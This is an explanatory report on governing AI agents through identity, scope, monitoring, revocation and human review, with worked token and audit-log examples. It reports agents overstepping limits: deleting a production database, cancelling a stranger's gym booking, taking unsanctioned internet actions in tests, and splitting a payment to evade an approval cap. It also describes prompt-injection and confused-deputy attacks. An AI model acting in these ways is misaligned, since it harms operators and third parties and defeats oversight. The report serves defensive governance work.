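# Governing AI agents: what identity and audit can do, and what monitoring, kill switches and human review must add

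## What are the layers of agent governance, and what question does each one answer?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes companies in finance, healthcare and information technology that already run agents through long chains of steps, mostly without anyone watching continuously.

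Agent governance is the set of rules and technical controls an organisation uses to keep its agents' actions within what it intends. The five layers of control are identity and audit, scope, monitoring, revocation and kill switches, and human review. The principles behind them are old, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, but they are hard to apply to software that works out its next step while it runs.

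### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model on its own produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email, run a program or submit a payment. The host software shows the model a description of each tool, and the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. The host executes the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that this loop may run many times for a single instruction.

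Each request of this kind is a tool call, whether it reads a file or deletes one. The number of tools has grown quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of these tools take actions.

Most useful tools require some form of login, so the agent needs a credential, which is a secret, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The simplest is an API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who holds it. An access token is usually narrower, because the service that issues it can limit what it permits and for how long. Neither shows the receiving system, such as a bank, why the model made a request, and a plain key does not let that system distinguish the intended agent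 from a hijacked one.

Governance of a chatbot could concentrate on outputs, because a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. A filter or a sceptical reader can stop a bad answer before it causes harm. An agent acts without that check unless someone builds one in. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* (2026) describes a case at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. In May 2026, an agent doing a routine job there found that its credentials did not match and responded by deleting the company's entire production database and the backups. The chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm.

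A filter that screens text for falsehood or abuse won't stop a well-formed deletion command, which contains neither. The control has to sit between the model's request and the system that executes it. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as a proposal and have the surrounding software decide whether to execute it.

An agent can also do damage without breaking through any barrier. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agents did this without escaping their test environment, which allowed them to do more than the testers intended.

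### Identity, permission and delegation

Authentication checks that an actor is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation determines whether an authenticated actor may do a particular thing. When a bank receives a payment request, authentication establishes whether it came from the company's payments agent, and authorisation determines whether that agent may send this amount to this account. An agent with a valid token can pass the first check and still lack authority for its request.

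Attribution links an action to the agent that took it and to the principal who answers for it, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Attribution easily fails when an agent works through an employee's own login. As FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* (2026) explains, the log may then show only the employee's account, so an investigator cannot tell whether the employee or the agent acted. Shared credentials are common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

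Delegation is passing authority from one party to another. A manager delegates a task to an agent, which may start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of it. The sequence of grants from the manager down to the last sub-agent is the delegation chain. Each grant has a scope, which is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times it covers. The accepted rule is that scope may only shrink down the chain. For example, a sub-agent summarising documents needs permission to read them but not to change them.

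People tend to delegate in ordinary language, though, which leaves the scope open. Surapani and colleagues give the example "triage these tickets". Someone who types this gives the agent a goal but doesn't say which tickets it may close, whom it may write to, or when its authority ends, so the model infers these limits.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's inputs that the agent wrongly follows as instructions. It works because the operator's rules, the user's request, and tool results such as emails, web pages and documents all reach the language model as text. Developers can mark some of that text as more authoritative, but this does not guarantee that the model will follow the marking.

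The attacker can type the instruction to the agent, which is the direct form, or plant it where the agent will read it later, which is the indirect form. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes phishing emails with instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

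Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. An agent may have permission to read a user's inbox, where any stranger can leave instructions. If the agent follows them, it acts with the user's authority, so the attacker does not need to steal a password or forge a token. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorisation.

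Agents also go wrong with no attacker involved. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published practices for handling such cases, and The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definition they adopted. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports, NIST now uses as its term for AI under an executive order of September 2026.)

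Under this definition, actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed. Knowing whether an action was instructed helps an investigator decide what to repair. A bank that receives a payment request cannot tell, so the controls around the agent have to handle both cases.

### The five layers

| Layer | What it consists of | Question it answers | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and audit | A separate identity and credential for each agent; an audit log, which is a record of actions that people can reconstruct and check later | Who acted, and for whom? | Identity before the action, audit after it |
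| Scope | Limits on actions, resources, amounts and times, ideally set by least privilege: only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them | What was possible? | Before |
| Monitoring | Observing agents while they work in order to detect actions that need a response | What is happening? | During |
| Revocation and kill switches | Withdrawing a credential or permission before it would have expired; a mechanism that halts an agent or a group of agents at once | Can it be stopped? | During |
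| Human review | A person's judgement on an action, sometimes through an approval gate, where the action waits until a person permits it | Should it happen? | Before, during or after |

In practice, the timings overlap. Software writes the audit log while the agent works, but the log is mostly useful afterwards, when someone reads it. An operator sets an agent's scope in advance, but the systems that receive its requests should check that scope again at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if they check only when the agent starts up, an attacker can exploit a stale permission. Revocation and kill switches stop future actions but don't reverse completed ones, such as a payment that has left the account.

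Human review can happen at any point. The directorate and its partner agencies recommend mandatory approval for some decisions, interruption while a task runs, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Human review is also the only layer in which someone judges whether an action should happen at all. A permission check compares a request with a rule written earlier, and a monitor compares behaviour with a rule or a usual pattern, so neither is much help when an action looks ordinary but is wrong in the circumstances. The agencies recommend some version of every layer.

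### An invented example: the invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent pays 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, averaging €1,000 each, and makes about 50 tool calls per invoice.

| | Per day | Per hour | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices paid | 2,000 | 250 | about 4.2 |
| Money paid out | €2,000,000 | €250,000 | about €4,170 |
| Tool calls | 100,000 | 12,500 | about 208 |

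On average, the agent completes an invoice every 14.4 seconds. Each invoice takes about fifty calls, one of which submits the payment. The others include opening the email, reading the attachment, looking up the supplier, finding the purchase order, comparing the amounts and writing an entry in the ledger. Most of these are harmless on their own, but a call that changes a supplier's bank details determines where the money will go.

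Suppose a fraudster sends a company's AI agent an invoice in a real supplier's name. The invoice includes a false notice that the supplier has a new bank account and an instruction to update the record before paying. The agent follows the instruction and pays €1,000 to the fraudster. The agent's credential was genuine, and the audit log correctly records the agent's identity and the company it works for.

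Scope limits would have prevented the loss if they had barred the agent from changing supplier records. A cap on payment size would not have helped, since this payment was exactly average. A monitor might have detected a new account number followed within seconds by a payment to it. Revoking the credential an hour later would have protected the invoices still waiting, but not the one already paid. A clerk who phoned the supplier before approving the payment would have discovered the fraud, but no clerk can make 250 such calls an hour.

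The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because everything happens under a trusted identity, which delays detection.

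### The dispute over identity

Sources disagree about how much of agent governance identity can provide. Ping Identity, which sells identity software, describes identity as the control plane for agents, the place from which an organisation authorises and traces everything they do. Entrust, another vendor, makes the same claim in *The Agentic Enterprise Needs a New Control Plane. It’s Identity* (2026). Otsuka and colleagues object that a perfectly authenticated agent can act outside its mandate immediately after authentication. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose valid permission to issue refunds does not settle whether it should issue a particular one.

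Part of the disagreement is over what "identity" means. The questions Entrust wants answered about an agent include how large a transaction it may make and how fast someone can revoke its authority, which are matters of scope and revocation. If identity means only knowing who acted and for whom, Surapani and colleagues are right to call it necessary but insufficient. The vendors are right that it is necessary, because a company that has lent an agent an employee's password cannot cancel that password without also locking out the employee.

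## How is an action traced to an agent and to the person who answers for it?

To trace a payment, an investigator has to get from a log entry to the agent that made the request, and from that agent to the principal. Nobody can add these links later, so the organisation has to register the agent beforehand, give it its own credential, make each service check that credential, and record whose authority the agent is using.

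### Registering the agent

An agent registry is an organisation's list of the agents it runs. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* recommends a template for each class of agent that sets out its purpose, required permissions, access conditions, owner and other metadata. For the invoice agent, the purpose might be "pay approved supplier invoices" and the owner might be the head of accounts payable. The owner answers for how the agent is set up. The principal for a task can be someone else, such as a clerk who asks the agent to pay one invoice.

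It is less clear what the metadata should contain. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked industry which details are essential to an agent's identity, and whether those details should stay fixed or change with the task. A developer who swaps the language model or adds a tool may change the agent's behaviour a great deal without changing its name. If the registry keeps version numbers for the model, the instructions and the tools, an investigator can tell which combination was running on a given day.

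Many agents are never registered. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, says a developer can create, modify or delete an agent inside a business application without involving the central identity system. Companies have a routine for employees who join, change jobs and leave, but often have no consistent record of the equivalent events for agents.

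Agents are also easy to copy, and some exist for only seconds. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents but found that it needed a separate one. The risks Kantara lists include identities that outlast their agents. People can't register such short-lived agents by hand, so the software that launches them has to create and close their identity records.

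### Issuing and checking a cryptographic identity

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for giving running software an identity that other software can verify. Engineers designed it for ordinary cloud programs, and NIST is considering it for agents. A SPIFFE identity is a name under the organisation's domain that ends in a path such as `/agents/invoice/0412`.

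SPIRE, the software that implements the standard, issues the identity when the agent starts. A SPIRE component on the same machine inspects the new process, including the user account it runs under and the software image it came from. It compares these details with an entry an administrator made in advance. If they match, the SPIRE server signs a certificate that binds the name to a public key, and the agent's software holds the matching private key. The certificate expires after about an hour by default, so SPIRE keeps renewing it.

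When the agent connects to the payments service, the service sends it fresh data to sign with the private key and checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. The private key never leaves the agent's machine, and nobody has to store a password in a configuration file where someone else could copy it.

This establishes that registered software is running where it should be, but not whom the agent is working for or whether injected text is steering the model. It may not even identify the individual agent, because many installations give every copy of a program the same name. If forty invoice agents share one SPIFFE identity, the log only narrows an action down to those forty, so either the name or the log entry needs an instance number.

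### Recording whose authority the agent uses

OAuth is a standard that lets one party use tokens to grant another limited access to a service. An extension called token exchange, published in January 2020 as RFC 8693, can put two identities in one token. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, claims that most agent systems still do not use it.

Suppose Maria, a clerk at the invented company, asks the invoice agent to pay an overdue invoice. The agent's software sends the company's authorisation server two tokens, one from Maria's signed-in session and one that proves the agent's own identity. The server checks that both are genuine and that company policy lets this agent act for Maria. It then signs a new token for the payments service. In simplified form, the new token contains:

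```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-0412" },
  "aud": "payments-service",
  "scope": "submit-payment",
  "exp": "10:05"
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority is being used, and the `act` (actor) field identifies the agent using it. The remaining fields restrict the token to one service and one kind of action, and set when it expires. The payments service verifies the server's signature and logs both names. If an agent altered either name, the signature check would fail.

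If the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to look up the supplier, the sub-agent's software requests a token of its own. The server places the earlier actor inside the new one:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent-0977",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-0412" }
  },
  "aud": "supplier-records",
  "scope": "read-supplier",
  "exp": "10:03"
}
```

Maria is still the subject. The `act` field, read from the outside in, shows the delegation chain in reverse. The sub-agent that made the request comes first, followed by the invoice agent that started it. The permission has narrowed from submitting a payment to reading a record.

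A token issued under RFC 8693 can still fail to identify the agent that acted. The actor's token is optional, and without it the server may issue a token that carries only Maria's name. The standard also tells services to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, so earlier actors are listed only for information. And an agent can hand its own token to a sub-agent, so that the log attributes the sub-agent's work to its parent. NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* warns that accountability can fragment in this way when one agent delegates to a second, which then calls a third.

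Some agents don't act for a particular person like Maria. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the cloud company KloudStax, suggests first working out whose work it is, the organisation's or an individual's. An agent that sorts support tickets works across all customers and should run as itself. An agent that changes infrastructure at an engineer's request should carry the engineer's identity as well as its own, and should be able to do only what both the agent and the engineer are allowed to do. By this test, the invoice agent's routine daily run is a job for the business, so its principal is the company, and the person responsible is listed in the registry.

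### How shared and stolen credentials break the link

The simplest way to set up an agent is to give it an existing credential. The NIST post *Back to the Future* (Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, August 2026) reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work logins. When an agent uses an employee's login, the log records its actions under the employee's name alone, even if a prompt injection made the agent export a customer list at 2 a.m., as in Darinor's example.

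The employee can then deny having acted, and the company has no evidence either way. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, which means having enough evidence that someone cannot credibly deny an action later. Financial transactions and the sharing of health records depend on it. NIST finds the same weakness in agents that run on an employee's own computer under the employee's account. Even an agent with its own identity can end up borrowing the user's, because the Model Context Protocol lets it ask the user for more information during a task, which may include a password. The protocol's documentation warns developers against using this feature to request sensitive information.

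A shared account also hides who made a request. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the hypothetical example of an employee who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account to grant it, the log shows only that a service account made the change. Nobody can later find out who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it. Security measures can create the same problem. Some organisations put a proxy between agents and services so that the agents never hold credentials themselves, but Thakker notes that if the proxy uses one credential for all of them, every agent looks identical in the logs.

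Long-lived keys also make it harder to tell who took an action. A service accepts an API key or other bearer token from whoever presents it. NIST notes that people often leave both unprotected in configuration files, documentation and even logs. When a key has been valid for a year, an investigator has to consider everyone who could have copied it in that year. There are far fewer people to consider when a token lasts five minutes.

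Proof-of-possession tokens shrink the group further. One version is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which NIST recommends as a defence against token theft. The agent's software generates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the software must send a short statement of the request's type, destination and time, signed with the private key. The service rejects the request if the signature does not match the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log file therefore cannot use it, and a successful request is good evidence that it came from wherever the private key is kept.

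DPoP does not protect against an attacker who controls the agent itself, because a hijacked agent still produces valid signatures. It also depends on the security of the server that issues the tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Someone with the signing key can put any name in a token, including that of an innocent agent. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized guidance on protecting such keys and on token lifetimes, revocation and logging.

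### What an audit record needs to contain

Most software logs were built to record which account did what, but an agent's log has to record several more things. The table below shows a possible record for the fraudulent change of bank details in the invoice example.

| Field | Example | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, version 3.2 | Which configuration was running |
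| Instance | 0412 | Which copy acted, and what else it did |
| Principal | The company, accounts payable | Who answers for the action |
| Delegation chain | Standing grant from the head of accounts payable to the invoice agent | How the agent came to have the authority |
| Tool | Update supplier record | What kind of action it was |
| Parameters | Supplier 881, old and new account numbers | What exactly changed |
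| Policy decision | Allowed, with the rule and its version | Whether the control failed or was never there |
| Approval | None required | Whether a person agreed, and to what |
| Result | Record updated at 10:02:14 | Whether the action took effect |

The record also needs a timestamp and an identifier shared by all the calls in one task. Each invoice takes about 50 tool calls, so without these an investigator would have to guess which email led to which change. The log should also include refused requests. Otherwise, if an agent tries a forbidden tool thirty times before finding a permitted one, the log won't show those attempts.

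The article about Emily argues that the record of an approval should state what she saw when she agreed, and that her agreement should cover only that. The agent should also be unable to produce the approval itself. If it can press its own approve button, the entry is not evidence that she agreed. For riskier requests, Biometric Update therefore suggests a biometric check or a tap on a passkey, a login credential held on the user's device.

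Booth and colleagues also asked how agents might log their intent. A model can write a reason for each action, which may help an investigator, but the reason may not match what caused the action. A log should therefore keep these reasons separate from facts that other systems recorded, such as a bank's confirmation of a payment.

A drawback of recording full parameters is that it copies bank details and personal data into the log. An organisation can keep these sensitive values in a separate, restricted store and put only a fingerprint of them in the main log.

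### Detecting changes to the log

An audit log is useful as evidence only if someone can check that nobody has changed it. Hash-chaining is the usual method. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and even a one-digit change to the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint 41 = hash(entry 41, fingerprint 40)

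If someone alters the account number in entry 40, the stored fingerprint for that entry no longer matches. If they recalculate it, fingerprint 41 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. But a forger with access to the whole file could recalculate every fingerprint. The organisation therefore has to copy the latest fingerprint at intervals to a place the forger cannot reach, such as a store run by another company. Checking the log against the last copy then shows whether anyone has changed entries written before that copy was made, or cut them from the end of the log.

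Hash-chaining cannot reveal an action that was never logged. If the agent makes 2,000 payments and the software logs 1,999, the chain of 1,999 entries still verifies. Someone can find the gap only by comparing the log with an independent record, here the bank statement. Actions that leave no trace elsewhere, such as reading a file, are harder to check this way.

For that reason, the agent should not write its own log. An agent with write access could leave out an entry because of a fault or an injected instruction, or delete old entries while clearing disk space. It is better to log at the gateway that passes tool calls to the services, or in the services themselves, using a credential the agent does not have. The gateway then writes the entry before it forwards the request, regardless of what the model has generated. Biometric Update reports that NIST's October tenets also call for a tamper-evident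 trail that the agent cannot alter.

Even this record covers only calls that go through the gateway. An agent that finds another route to the internet, or finds a working key that someone left in a file, can act without being recorded.

### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn these separate standards into instructions organisations could follow. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercial products, published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The NCCoE proposed applying existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents inside organisations, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for a later stage. It asked how to bind an agent's actions to a person's authorisation and how to make logs tamper-proof.

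According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST received about 650 emailed replies, most with dozens of pages attached. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said the community was divided over whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, with more people favouring adaptation. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a similar view in the filings to a separate NIST request on agent security, with a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

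The August post, which drew on these comments, argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the user or system that operates them. It added that the problems it described had troubled identity systems for decades, and warned that people who face too many approval requests stop reading them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three co-authors, followed in October and sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that standards and products do not yet meet every tenet.

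The project now includes consumer uses but has not yet produced a working demonstration. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November, still describes the demonstration as planned. The project's home page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as soliciting comments, which NIST now reviews on a rolling basis. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example systems and build details. Until the guide appears, organisations have a list of suitable standards and a set of aims, but have to work out how to combine the standards themselves.

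### Proposals for agent identifiers

Researchers proposed identifiers for AI systems before most companies had agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and linking it to information such as safety certifications and past incidents. The IDs are meant to help outsiders who encounter a system and know nothing about it. An investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and a victim may not know whom to contact to have a malfunctioning system shut down. Aviation solves a similar problem by identifying each aircraft as well as its model.

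An ID of this kind describes the system but does not prove that a particular person authorised it to do something. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove that authorisation, building on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the related standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states the limits of the agent's authority. A website could check all three before dealing with the agent. Both papers argue for designs but give little evidence of how they would perform in use.

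Tobin South then brought the idea to the OpenID Foundation, the industry body responsible for OpenID Connect, by editing its October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The paper recommended that agents act under explicitly delegated authority instead of impersonating users. It described existing standards as adequate for agents inside one organisation, but not for agents that cross organisational boundaries, keep working long after the user has left, or start other agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026) remained cautious in its reply to NIST's request on agent security, describing a gap between the fine-grained results people expect from identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

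### Agents from outside the organisation

Inside a company, one authorisation server can verify every agent, but a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent has no such server to rely on. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* describes how Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, and complained that it did not identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads.

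Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short piece of text in each web request. Any program can send the same text, so it doesn't prove who sent it, and an agent that omits it looks like a person using a browser. A cryptographic signature would be much harder to fake, but the shop would still have to decide whose signatures to accept. Companies solved this problem for employees by agreeing on protocols that let one organisation vouch for its people to another. The article finds no equivalent for agents that companies have adopted, although drafts exist. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of exploring authenticators that bind an agent to its user.

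Some people would object on privacy grounds even if the protocols worked. A person can look around a bookshop, or read about an illness online, without giving a name. If each agent had to carry an identifier tied to a verified person, every site it visited could record who sent it, and sites could combine their records. A stronger tie would expose the person more, and Entrust, which sells identity verification, recommends biometric checks on the human behind an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that agent identifiers and activity logs raise problems of privacy and concentrated power, since whoever holds the records learns a great deal about the users.

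Pseudonyms can partly protect a user's privacy. An issuer that knows the user can give the agent a different identifier for each site, so that two sites cannot match their records, and disclose the user's name only under a court order or another agreed procedure. The issuer still holds the link, however, and users have to trust it. Another approach is to ask for identification only where the stakes justify it. *IDs for AI Systems* considered IDs most warranted where a system could have a large effect on the world, and gave financial transactions and contact with real people as examples. On that view, an agent could read a shop's catalogue anonymously but would need an identifier to buy something.

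Such rules don't constrain an agent whose operator ignores them. Biometric Update reports that John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's risk group, considers agents that pose as human users one of the biggest risks. To catch them, a site might have to ask visitors to prove they are human, which would extend the privacy problem to people who have never used an agent.

### What attribution makes possible

Attribution lets an operator stop one agent without stopping the rest. Suppose five copies of the invoice agent together pay 250 invoices an hour. If all five use one API key, cancelling it halts every payment. If each has its own credential, the operator can cancel instance 0412's credential, and the other four can still pay 200 invoices an hour. Operators who expect a cancellation to halt every payment may hesitate until they are certain something is wrong.

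An investigator can also use the log to trace the stolen €1,000 to instance 0412, then use the task identifier to find the change of bank details a few seconds earlier and the email that the agent had just read. The investigator can then search for other agents that read emails from the same sender, and for other payments to the same bank account. If the agents shared an account and there were no task identifiers, the investigator would have to search up to 100,000 tool calls for each day of operation.

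Assigning liability requires more than a good log. Suppose the records prove that the agent acted for the company, under a grant from the head of accounts payable, and that no rule prevented the change. That rules out some explanations, such as a clerk's fraud, but leaves open whether the loss falls on the company, the supplier of the agent or the bank. At a panel covered by Biometric Update, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that, for now, protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card regulations. A substantial body of law also covers delegation, but it was written for estate agents and other human representatives. Under that law, a court compares the evidence of a transaction with the authority that the principal gave, and a signed delegation chain is evidence of that authority.

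## Why does knowing who acted not settle whether the action was acceptable?

A signed delegation chain can show that a principal gave an agent authority, but not that the agent used it acceptably. The principal may never have wanted the action, or the action may have harmed someone who had no say in it. Attribution leaves five gaps, and better records narrow only some of them.

### A correctly identified agent can do the wrong thing

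In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked an agent to book his gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks. It found a way to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the difference as several weeks, while *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) gives it as months.

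Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, then told Andrew that he had moved up to third. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it replied that it could not add the person back.

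The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case the day after the report. It said the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and gave the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. The agent told Andrew which agent had acted and for whom, so he did not need an audit log to find out.

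The evidence for the case is thin. The agency's notice relies on ABC's report. Some readers of Schneier's blog doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. Another reader questioned why Andrew was alarmed, since he had asked to move up the list.

That reader's question is difficult because instructions rarely say everything the person means. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which site, which customers or which methods. US agency law, which governs people who act for others, expects a human agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to ask. By that standard, Andrew's agent should have asked before it tried a cancellation on a real person.

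Andrew's approval would not have made the cancellation acceptable either, because a stranger would still have lost a place. Kolt warns that an agent that serves only its user may harm other people, for example by charging some customers unfairly high prices. An organisation therefore has to decide both what it wants from its agents and what they may do to outsiders. Popovski's *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, written for the Governance Institute of Australia, recommends that boards approve a statement of authority for each agent, setting out which decisions it may make and which ones people must review.

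### A record comes after the harm

Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent send one payment in a hundred to the wrong account, which comes to 20 payments, or €20,000, a day. The company can lose €20,000 before anyone notices if it reviews the log every evening, and €100,000 if it reviews the log only on Fridays. A more detailed log would make the fault easier to diagnose, but the company would have lost the same amount by the time someone read it.

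How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. If an agent changes a supplier's account number, the log entry contains the old one, so a clerk can restore it in a minute. The clerk can also cancel a payment scheduled for the next morning. But a company can't take back a customer list that an agent has emailed to a stranger, and it may never recover money that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

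Some actions also destroy the evidence of other actions. In another hypothetical case, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agent's audit record may show the deletion accurately, but the company has lost the firewall's record of who connected to its network.

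### Permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one

A permission check normally examines one request at a time. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for any payment above €5,000, and the invoice agent receives an invoice for €12,000. The agent's request to pay it fails, so it makes three payments of €4,000. The log correctly marks each payment as allowed because it is within the limit, but together the payments defeat the purpose of the rule.

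Different kinds of permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email can leak data by doing one after the other. If one sub-agent reads the records and another sends the email, neither has done anything unusual on its own. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a minor error into a serious incident.

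A reader's comment under NIST's August post describes the same difficulty. The reader writes that an organisation can lose track of whether the work still matches the authority it originally gave, even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid.

Attribution does help here, because an investigator can find the three payments with a simple log search and add them up if they share a task identifier. But someone still has to have decided that the total matters. Software can apply a rule to a sequence of actions before the last one goes through, but a log of who made each payment doesn't supply the rule.

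### A log may name the agent without showing the cause

An investigator who knows that agent instance 0412 changed a supplier's bank details still has to find out why. The same log entry could have several causes, each needing a different fix.

| Possible cause | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster put an instruction in an email | Stop emails from triggering changes to bank details | The company |
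| The company told the agent to keep supplier records up to date | Rewrite the instruction | The company |
| A new version of the model follows text in attachments more readily | Return to the old version or retrain the model | The company or the model's developer |
| The tool's description did not mention that changes take effect at once | Correct the description | The tool's supplier |

The cause of an error is harder to find when several agents share the work. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, one agent plans a task, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action. The result is wrong, but each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are split between them. The agencies also warn that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt again, so rerunning a task once may not reproduce the error.

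Rerunning an agent many times can help investigators find out why it acted as it did. Suppose an agent changed bank details after receiving a suspicious email. If it makes the same change in 80 of 100 test runs that include the email, and in none of 100 runs without it, the email was almost certainly part of the cause. Investigators can run this test only if the company has kept the model version, instructions and data that the agent had on the day. The test also doesn't show why the agent had permission to change bank details. That may be the result of a decision someone made months earlier, which no record of the agent's actions would include.

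### The confused deputy

The cause is especially hard to find when an attacker gets a trusted program to carry out the attack. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, and they could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information.

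The University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, show how this goes wrong. The compiler also has permission to update the system's billing file, which customers cannot change. A customer names the billing file as the place for the debugging information. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write to that file and lets it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler could write to the customer's files on the customer's authority and to the billing file on its own. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write, not whose authority it was using. A log would have correctly recorded that the compiler wrote to the billing file.

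The procurement agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is a modern version of the compiler. When the attacker uses it to alter contracts and approve payments, almost everything in the log is true. The agent did make the changes, and the company had given it broad enough access to make them. But the log does not show that the requests came from an attacker through a compromised tool.

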